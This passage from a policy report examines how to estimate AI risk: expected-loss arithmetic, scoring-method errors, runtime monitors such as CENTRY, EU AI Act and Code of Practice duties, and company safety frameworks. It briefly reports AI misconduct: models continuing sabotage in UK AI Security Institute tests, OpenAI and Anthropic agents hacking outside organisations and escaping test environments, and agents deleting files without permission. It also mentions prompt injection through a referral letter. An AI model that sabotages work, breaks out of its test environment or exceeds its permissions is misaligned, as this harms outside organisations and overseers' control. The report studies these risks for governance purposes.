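### Rates that differ between settings

The calculation needs a rate for the whole deployment, but a test may cover only part of it. Suppose Model B's rate of one in a million holds for domestic payments, which are 90% of its runs, while the rate for foreign payments, the other 10%, is one in 10,000. The 9 million domestic runs produce 9 cases a year and the 1 million foreign runs produce 100, for a total of 109. An assessor who tested only domestic payments and applied that rate to all 10 million runs would predict 10 cases, about one-eleventh of the true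 number. Testing only foreign payments would give 1,000 cases, about nine times the true number.

Even the correct average rate can give the wrong estimate of loss. Suppose 1% of the domestic cases and 50% of the foreign ones do damage. About 50 cases would then be harmful, nearly all of them foreign. An assessor who averaged these two rates over all runs would get 5.9%, multiply it by 109 cases and expect only about 6 harmful ones. This estimate is too low because the average gives domestic payments 90% of the weight, although they produce only 8% of the cases.

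The remedy is to calculate each setting separately and add the results:

Expected loss = sum over settings of (Runs × Rate × Share harmful × Loss per case)

But every extra setting needs its own data, and even a thousand clean runs in one setting cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%. It therefore makes sense to split a deployment only where there is some reason to expect the rates to differ. The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests provided such a reason, since some models that never sabotaged a fresh task did continue sabotage already under way.

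### Errors from multiplying and adding scores

Many assessors have no measurements and use scores from 1 to 5 instead. These scores are usually ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order.

In this invented example, likelihood and impact are scored on scales where each step is a factor of ten. A likelihood score of 1 means one case a year, and a score of 5 means 10,000. An impact score of 1 means $100, and a score of 5 means $1 million.

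| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product of scores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small errors | 5 | 1 | 5 | $1 million |
| Occasional larger errors | 2 | 3 | 6 | $100,000 |

The risk with the higher product has a tenth of the expected loss. The assessor should have added the scores instead. Each step on these scales is a factor of ten, so the scores behave like logarithms. The sums are 6 and 5, which rank the two risks correctly. Multiplying would be correct if a 4 meant twice as much as a 2. If a questionnaire doesn't specify how much a step represents, an assessor can't tell whether to add or multiply.

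Adding propensity and exposure scores overstates risk when only one of them is zero. A model that nobody runs has an expected loss of zero, but if an assessor weights the two scores equally and adds them, the model can still get up to half the maximum risk score because of its propensity.

Both problems appear in a published scoring system. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 kinds of vulnerability and scored each kind. They multiply a likelihood (L) and an impact (I), each from 0 to 5, bend the product into a curve that levels off, and then add five weighted ratings:

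Score = 0.35 × (1 − e^(−0.12 × L × I)) + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The constant 0.12 reproduces the published scores. The ratings run from 0 to 1 and cover the sensitivity of the context (C), the level of regulation (G), technical exposure (T), exposure in the environment of use (E) and the risk that remains after safeguards (R). For a public chat assistant, these ratings add 0.438 to every vulnerability's score. Two vulnerabilities with a likelihood of zero therefore score 0.438, more than half the score of the highest-scoring vulnerability, discriminatory outcomes (0.770).

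The zeros here come from a ranking of how often people report each kind of incident. The data include a few incidents of both kinds, so it would be wrong to treat either as impossible. But the formula would give the same 0.438 to something that could not happen.

Multiplying likelihood by impact also causes a problem. Breaches of data protection law, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, score slightly lower than the copying of a model, with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3. Whether that order is right depends on how much worse an impact of 5 is than an impact of 3, which the scale doesn't define. Muhammad and colleagues also run a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score 10,000 times while randomly varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% either way. This measures the effect of small errors in those inputs, but it cannot reveal an error in the way the formula combines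 them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in every risk estimate, because different routes to harm need different ingredients. A criminal can do serious damage with an AI system that has almost no autonomy, but multiplying by an autonomy score near zero would put the estimated risk near zero. An assessor can avoid this by multiplying only the steps that a given route requires, then adding the expected losses from separate routes.

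### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent.

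Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why probabilistic risk assessment does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody anticipated, and its developer may retrain it before the analysis is finished.

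Assessors can analyse routes to harm without estimating exact probabilities. They go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the ratings into a report card.

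The analysis therefore includes access from the start, since affordances are on the list. The bands also show how little anyone knows. If the likelihood is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the loss is between $1 million and $10 million, the expected loss is between $100 and $10,000.

The inputs are assessors' judgements, based on tests, attempts to break the system and experience with similar systems. No one knows whether the ratings match the harm that later occurs. Jackson, Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that AI risk modelling in general lacks the means to check its predictions against outcomes.

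### Building scenarios before estimating them

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that assessors should write out the causal steps from hazard to harm before they estimate anything. Otherwise they tend to measure what is easy to measure, usually capability. The paper treats a capability score as an input to a risk model and not as its result. A propensity score is likewise an input.

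Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries manage risk: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A bank could do the same by estimating its losses from an AI agent's mistaken payments and requiring that the agent can never switch off the bank's fraud checks. Touzet and colleagues think such guarantees are hard to give for today's AI models because nobody fully understands how the models work. A limit that the bank enforces outside the model may be easier to guarantee.

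This approach would base its estimates on structured expert judgement, test results and incidents. Touzet and colleagues describe a method but leave its validation, including the link between laboratory tests and real-world risk, to later work.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), argues for using numbers even when they are poor, because a vague prediction, such as that AI will "significantly" increase attacks, is hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster instead predicts two to five times as many attacks and the prediction turns out false, they can learn from the error.

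### A numerical model of cyber misuse

The same research group applied the method to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each they estimated

Expected annual loss = Attackers × Attempts per attacker × Chance of success × Damage per successful attack

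Together, the first two terms correspond to "runs" in the estimate for Models A and B, but they count what people do with an AI system rather than what the system does by itself.

To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They assume the attacker must succeed at every step, so small improvements at each step compound. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of five steps succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attacker succeeds 17% of the time.

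Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI, using reports from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two sets of security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimated what each term would be if an AI could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

This work demands a lot from experts. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part, for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary security experts.

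On the ransomware scenario, where Jackson and colleagues could compare the AI's estimates with those of human experts, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the AI's and the experts' estimates of the increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to judge the risk of language models is circular, since the judging models may share the blind spots of the models they assess.

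Estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimators reasoned that unreliable tools could hinder a skilled attacker, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Their estimates without AI included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The AI estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where little else had changed. Someone who saw only the final figures could easily mistake part of this drop for a benefit of AI.

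The study also holds one part of exposure fixed by assuming that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets past the model's safeguards. They left it out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading models. A model's propensity to refuse harmful requests would enter the estimate through this term.

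The term for safeguards should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose attacks cost $100 million a year without AI and $150 million with it. If safeguards stop attackers from using the AI in 80% of cases, the expected loss is $110 million, which is the original $100 million plus 20% of the added $50 million. Multiplying the whole $150 million by 20% would give $30 million, which wrongly assumes that the safeguards also prevent attacks that don't involve AI.

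The risk figures without AI draw on past attacks, but nobody has checked the estimated effect of AI against later attacks. Murray and colleagues say no objective data connect a score on their security tasks to an increase in any of the four terms. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend using the results only for comparisons, such as ranking risks by priority.

### Estimating risk while a system runs

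An alternative is to estimate risk continuously after deployment. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from the usual definition of risk as expected harm:

R = sum over outcomes of (Loss × Probability)

A monitor cannot observe R directly, so CENTRY estimates it from what the AI system receives and does. It predicts the next interaction and measures how much the actual one differs. It then updates its estimates of the risk posed by the data, the hardware and the model, each of which has a risk budget. If an estimate exceeds its budget, CENTRY can intervene, for example by restricting the data or computing power that the AI system uses.

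CENTRY can learn from the observed interactions and also from records in which investigators have traced a behaviour to its cause. These records may come from experiments, incident reports or audits, and there may be few of them at first.

CENTRY's definition of risk includes the number of people and systems that could be affected, but its three sources of risk do not include the deployment's context, human oversight or external tools. Banerjee and Raju call this a deliberately restricted first version and say that others could add these sources. If an agent's risk rose because someone gave it a payment tool, CENTRY would have to attribute the increase to the data, the hardware or the model. A monitor that looks for surprises may also miss harm that has been constant since the first day.

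Banerjee and Raju support the design with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example. The proofs depend on assumptions that someone would have to check in each deployment. One theorem puts an upper bound on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk, but it assumes that the monitor already has an accurate description of how the risk has shifted and uses it correctly. Even with such proofs, someone would still have to compare the estimates with harm that actually occurred.

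The monitor's false alarms also increase with volume. If the estimate follows a bell curve, as they assume, an alarm set three standard deviations above normal sounds falsely in about 0.13% of checks. A system that runs a million checks a day would produce about 1,300 false alarms a day.

### Missing data and false precision

Jackson and colleagues wrote their review after a workshop with 22 experts. Several of them, including Murray, helped develop the methods they criticise. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and there are few good records of near misses. Waiting for the data would defeat the models' purpose, which is to help prevent those catastrophes.

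The parts of a risk estimate are easier to check than the total. Controlled trials can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and operators can count runs from their logs. OpenAI has compared its predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real traffic. Checking one term does not validate the total, but it can show whether that term is badly wrong.

More detail does not always improve an estimate. Workshop participants warned that an elaborate model with poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Each new term may depend on any of the others, so a model with five terms has 10 pairs to consider and one with ten terms has 45. Most current models assume that the terms are independent, which is rarely justified.

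Assuming that the errors are independent can understate the chance of a large error. Suppose the assessor's rate for Model B and the estimated loss per case each have a 10% chance of being three times too low. If the two errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that the risk estimate is nine times too low. But both errors may have the same cause, such as a test that left out complicated payments, which are larger and harder for the model to handle. The chance of a ninefold error could then be as high as 10%.

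Nobody can model every route to harm, so adding up the risks from the modelled routes will often give only a lower bound on the total risk. A low sum is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Rare extreme losses

A correct expected loss can also be a poor guide to what will happen. Model B's average loss of $100,000 per harmful case could come from 999 cases in 1,000 that cost $1,000 each and one that costs about $99 million. In a year with five harmful cases, there would then be a more than 99% chance that the company loses only $5,000, rather than the expected $500,000. Even after ten such years, there is a 95% chance that the expensive case has not yet occurred, so a risk estimate based on the company's own records would probably be a hundred times too low.

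Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they handle extreme events poorly, because they asked experts for averages and ranges, and people find it hard to judge extreme events that way. They suggest modelling the extremes separately and think decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount. For Model B, the company would want to know that it has about a 0.5% chance each year of losing $99 million, especially if such a loss would bankrupt it.

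### Adversaries who adapt

Attackers choose where to attack, so the mix of settings does not stay fixed. Suppose criminals discover that Model B makes far more mistakes with foreign payments. If they could turn all 10 million runs into foreign ones, the average mistake rate would rise about ninefold without any change in the model. Real criminals control only some of the runs, but they try to make those runs cause large losses.

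Defenders also adapt, but Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. This omission may make their estimates too high. They also mention that the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, now increasingly just steals them. An estimate of the damage per attack based on its earlier methods would be out of date.

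An assessor could build such reactions into the risk model, but this adds terms that nobody has data for. Jackson and colleagues describe the alternative of keeping the model simple and revising it often. Participants broadly agreed that a new attack, a much more capable AI model or a failed assumption should trigger a revision, even if none was scheduled. Some doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

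### Decisions that rough estimates can support

The best reply to these objections is that many decisions do not need an exact figure. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different estimates of the annual damage and still agree on which of three safeguards would reduce it most. They recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. But agreement is reassuring only if the models differ in their data and assumptions. Three models that use the same incident reports and all assume independence could easily all be wrong at once.

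The precision an estimate needs depends on the decision, as the two invented deployments show. Suppose the assessor knows the number of runs from logs and the harmful share from testing permissions, but the rate and the loss per case could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Model A's expected loss then lies between about $110 and $9,000, and Model B's between about $56,000 and $4.5 million. The ranges do not overlap, so a company with money to secure only one of them should choose Model B. The same estimate is too imprecise to show whether $1 million is enough to cover Model B's losses.

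If each of the four terms could be wrong by a factor of three, even the comparison between the models would be unreliable, because Model A's loss could be as high as $81,000 and Model B's as low as about $6,200. The assessor could make the comparison reliable again by counting the runs and checking what each model's permissions allow, without retesting either model's propensity.

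## What laws and company safety frameworks ask for

An assessor can count a model's runs and check its permissions only if someone keeps records of them. European rules call for developers of the most advanced models to describe much of this information, but developers still define the risk levels that trigger safeguards mainly by capability. Company frameworks cover deployment less fully than the European rules do, and California law mostly holds companies to the commitments in their own frameworks.

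### Reach in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Most of these models qualify because their training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model individually, and it must consider the model's reach when deciding whether to do so.

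Two of the Act's recitals explain the reasoning. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but impose no duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. It adds that autonomy, access to tools and release strategy influence these risks, and it mentions models that could control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. The recital therefore touches on access, use and dependence.

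Recital 111 of the EU AI Act would treat a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities (capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models) or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. On this reading, a model could qualify through wide use alone.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is narrower than the recital's test. The risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and reach is only one of the ways its impact can become significant. A very popular model that was well behind the most advanced ones might therefore meet the recital's test without meeting the definition. Röttger and colleagues had such models in mind when they wrote their study of reach.

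Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it designates a model. Three of them involve exposure:

- The Commission considers the tools a model has access to, along with its autonomy and scalability, as part of evaluating its capabilities.
- It considers whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. It must presume so once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
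- It considers the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no threshold.

A model made available to 10,000 business users meets one criterion for systemic risk, but the Commission must still make an overall assessment. The threshold is also a rough measure of exposure. A model available to 10,000 small shops reaches it even if few of them use the model, and neither this criterion nor the number of end-users counts the patients of a hospital that uses the model.

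None of the seven criteria concerns how much critical systems depend on a model. The Commission uses the Annex to make its decision, so a provider does not have to measure something merely because the Annex lists it.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, sets out providers' duties in more detail. A provider that does not sign it has to show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting.

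Those experts favour a narrow scope. They drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which would make it hard to designate a model because of its reach alone.

Within that scope, the chapter treats exposure as a separate matter from how a model behaves. Its Appendix 1.3 divides the possible sources of systemic risk into three lists. The first contains capabilities, such as hacking or long-term planning. The second contains propensities, such as lawlessness, discriminatory bias and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. The third contains "affordances and other systemic risk sources", including:

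- access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure
- the level of human oversight
- the number of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another company's product
- interactions with other AI systems
- the vulnerability of the environment that the model could affect

This list covers nearly all of deployment exposure, but signatories do not have to measure every item on it. The chapter lists the items as potential sources of risk, for use in identifying risks. Signatories must analyse the relevant characteristics of each risk they consider, and the chapter gives a risk's sources as one example of such a characteristic.

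The difference between a requirement and an example runs through the whole chapter:

| Step | What a signatory commits to do | What the chapter offers as an example or option |
|---|---|---|
| Testing during development and use | Run lighter tests at suitable trigger points | Set these points by user access or affordances |
| Full model evaluations | Match the expected context of use | Give the model equivalent tools and scaffolds |
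| Setting risk tiers | Define them by capabilities | Add propensities, risk estimates or other measures |
| Reporting to the EU | Describe the model's affordances and its past and expected use | |
| Updating the report | Update it when the case for accepting the risk is materially weakened | Treat new tools or changed uses as such a case |

Of these rules, the one on full evaluations, in Appendix 3.2, most strongly supports tests that reflect deployment. It requires signatories' evaluations to at least match the model's expected use, based on the products they plan or are considering building with it. Signatories must also take account of products that use similar models, if they know of those products and cannot rule out a similar use. A developer that knows hospitals have given its earlier model write access to patient records would therefore have trouble justifying a decision to test the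 new model only as a chatbot.

Even with the right tools, a test is not fully realistic. The chapter also requires external validity, which a signatory may show by documenting how the test differs from real use, so that an assessor at least knows where to be careful.

Exposure plays a much smaller role in risk tiers, which signatories use to decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it requires. For the main systemic risks, signatories must define the tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may also include propensities and risk estimates. A signatory could therefore put two models with the same capability score in the same tier, even if one runs in a closed laboratory and the other operates payment systems in 20 countries. It would still have to consider that difference when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, because that decision must draw on the whole risk analysis.

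The chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, so access and use should affect the result even where they do not define a tier. But it accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate" as well as a number, so a signatory could comply without counting anything.

### When a change in access calls for a new assessment

Each signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that the explanation has been seriously weakened. The chapter's examples of such reasons include access to additional tools and changes in how people use the model or in the products built on it.

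The timing depends on who makes the change. The chapter counts the same model with different tools as a different version, so a developer that adds a payment tool to its own agent has probably changed the model. If the change is serious enough to require an update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend a similar audit, but for every change in affordances.

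If a hospital itself connects the model to patient records, the developer may never find out. The developer has to update the report only after it learns of a change that weakens its case, and then within a reasonable time. Signatories must document how their model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. They must also monitor their models after release, including as part of any products they run themselves.

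The most capable models need an updated report at least every six months. A signatory can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. It is unclear whether growth in users counts as a change in affordances, because the chapter lists user numbers under the heading of "affordances and other" sources. A model might therefore grow from one million users to 100 million and arguably keep the exemption. The general duty to update would still apply if that growth seriously weakened the case for accepting the risk.

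Another exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed. It relieves the signatory of outside evaluations, among other duties. A model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to occur.
2. The model scores no higher on tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
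3. No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A new agent that can control equipment in power stations should not count as similarly safe to an old chatbot, even if it has the same scores, tendencies and safeguards. A developer might argue that it does, because the third condition does not name affordances. But the agent creates an obvious new route to harm, which breaks the first condition. The chapter's glossary also counts against this argument, since it describes similarly safe models as a kind of "similar model", a term that includes affordances.

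The omission matters more for gradual changes. If the old chatbot had access to a few companies' databases and its successor has access to thousands, the written scenario may stay the same even though far more harm is possible. The developer would then have to notice that the larger number of databases is itself a reasonable ground to expect more risk.

The rules on criticality become much firmer after an incident. Signatories must report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

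### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the Commission, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

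The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an October speech that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly received such requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

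Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the incidents happened during tests, which raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that gets out of its test environment. Some lawyers think it does not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Their argument seems weaker for a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong. The Code commits its signatories to assess risk throughout development.

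If the Act applied only from a model's release, a developer's account of exposure would have to cover the access its customers' agents have, but could leave out the access its own agents have during tests, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's incidents.

By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves and that the EU needs the means to check their claims.

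Martino Lena makes the related criticism that providers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. The choice of which deployments to test seems worth including, because a developer that tests a chatbot and sells an agent may still have followed every step of its own procedure.

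The EU has postponed its separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, some until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the Act will require certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start. They must describe how long and how often they will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how people will oversee it, and they must update the assessment if these facts change. The Commission has published a draft template, which Uuk says is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Of all these rules, this one covers exposure most directly. It applies to deployers, who can describe how they will use the system but are the least able to test the model's propensities.

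### What triggers safeguards at four companies

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies. Their account of the four best-known ones suggests that deployment matters mainly in choosing safeguards, after a capability has triggered them:

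| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | Where deployment comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | Tiers of capability | Safeguards have to withstand people with realistic access and resources |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Possible safeguards include monitoring use and limiting access to vetted users |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | Its case for strong security considers what people could do with unrestricted access to the model |
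| Meta | The ability to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The scenarios describe the target and its defences |

Anthropic has since replaced the version in the table with a new one, which it released in February 2026.

OpenAI sets a specific threshold for AI self-improvement. A model crosses it by producing an improvement as large as the one from the o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The threshold measures an effect on research, but not how many people use the model or which systems rely on it.

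Meta starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works back to the capabilities that would make it possible. In one scenario, a model breaks into a company network without human help, even though the network has the latest security updates and requires more than a password to log in. The trigger therefore specifies how well defended the target is, so a model that could break into only badly defended networks would not meet it, even if most real networks were badly defended.

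The word "uniquely" also makes Meta's threshold depend on what else is available. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's might not count. The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic contained similar clauses. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Such clauses take account of the world outside the model, but they could let several companies lower their standards together.

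Other frameworks account more directly for the circumstances of use. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of potential harms from low to very high. Nvidia multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability, which makes sense only if the steps on its scales have a defined size.

A Chinese framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, includes deployment in risk analysis from the start. Assessors must describe each risk in terms of the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables the harm. For the hospital agent, these might be a records system with write access, an attacker who plants false instructions in a referral letter, and the model's ability to edit medication lists.

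### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues rated each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. Definite commitments score higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

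| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

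The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so many of the gaps are in things that at least one company already does. But it would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that the methods themselves are immature.

Risk modelling was weak at almost every company. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the others scored between 4% and 29%. xAI had published five concrete steps by which somebody might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company gave the probability or severity of the scenarios it had modelled, and none clearly committed to revising its risk models when testers found something unexpected.

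Outsiders cannot calculate an expected loss from a framework that says how much harm a company wants to avoid but not how likely that harm may be. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the company would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of such harm each year.

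Several other low scores concern facts that change after release. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking risk factors outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's full capabilities. Nine scored 10% or less on watching for new kinds of risk during deployment. A company with these gaps could follow its framework perfectly and still not notice that customers had given its model control over payments.

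These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company can score well despite breaking detailed promises, or badly because its document is short, even if its practices are good. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework called for. The criteria also cover whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is good, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is far too high.

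Cohere came last overall but got the highest score, 75%, for how it decides which risks are most severe and probable. It also rejected some of the catastrophic risks that the criteria emphasise, arguing that the evidence for them was immature. A reader who cares mainly about ordinary business deployments might rank the companies differently.

Other assessors already score the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

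### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework must also cover models that a company uses internally. This is useful for assessing exposure, since a developer's own agents may have broad access to its code and computers long before any customer can use the model.

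A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

The California penalty depends on how precise a company's promises are. Suppose one developer promises to retest its agent within 30 days of giving it a new payment tool, and another promises to consider further testing "as appropriate". If both wait six months to retest, the first has clearly broken its promise, while the second can say it considered testing and found it unnecessary. The first developer has the better framework but the greater risk of a fine, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend the vaguer wording.

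## The arguments for and against making exposure part of an evaluation

Whether an evaluation should cover exposure is part of a wider dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, summarise both sides. Advocates of regulating uses say it lets developers experiment without licences and detailed technical standards. Those who favour regulating models say this puts the burden on developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they like. An evaluator faces the narrower question of whether a finding should describe a model wherever it runs or only in a particular deployment.

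### The case for measuring exposure

The case for including exposure has four premises:

1. A risk assessment should estimate how much harm to expect.
2. That harm depends on exposure as well as on the model's propensities.
3. Exposure differs greatly between deployments of the same model.
4. Assessors can observe and limit exposure now, while propensities are hard to measure.

If all four are true, an assessment that covers only propensity leaves out much of the risk, including the part that is easiest to change.

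Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They hold that most questions about AI safety cannot be answered without knowing how people will use the model. For example, a phishing e-mail may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link. The same text could appear in an ordinary work e-mail. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing e-mails only by refusing to write any e-mails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend defences outside the model, such as e-mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

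Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, that are harmful whatever anyone does with them. An agent's tendency to delete files without permission is closer to an accident than to misuse, so their essay is a good reason to measure exposure but a poor reason to neglect propensity.

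### Objections to the case for exposure

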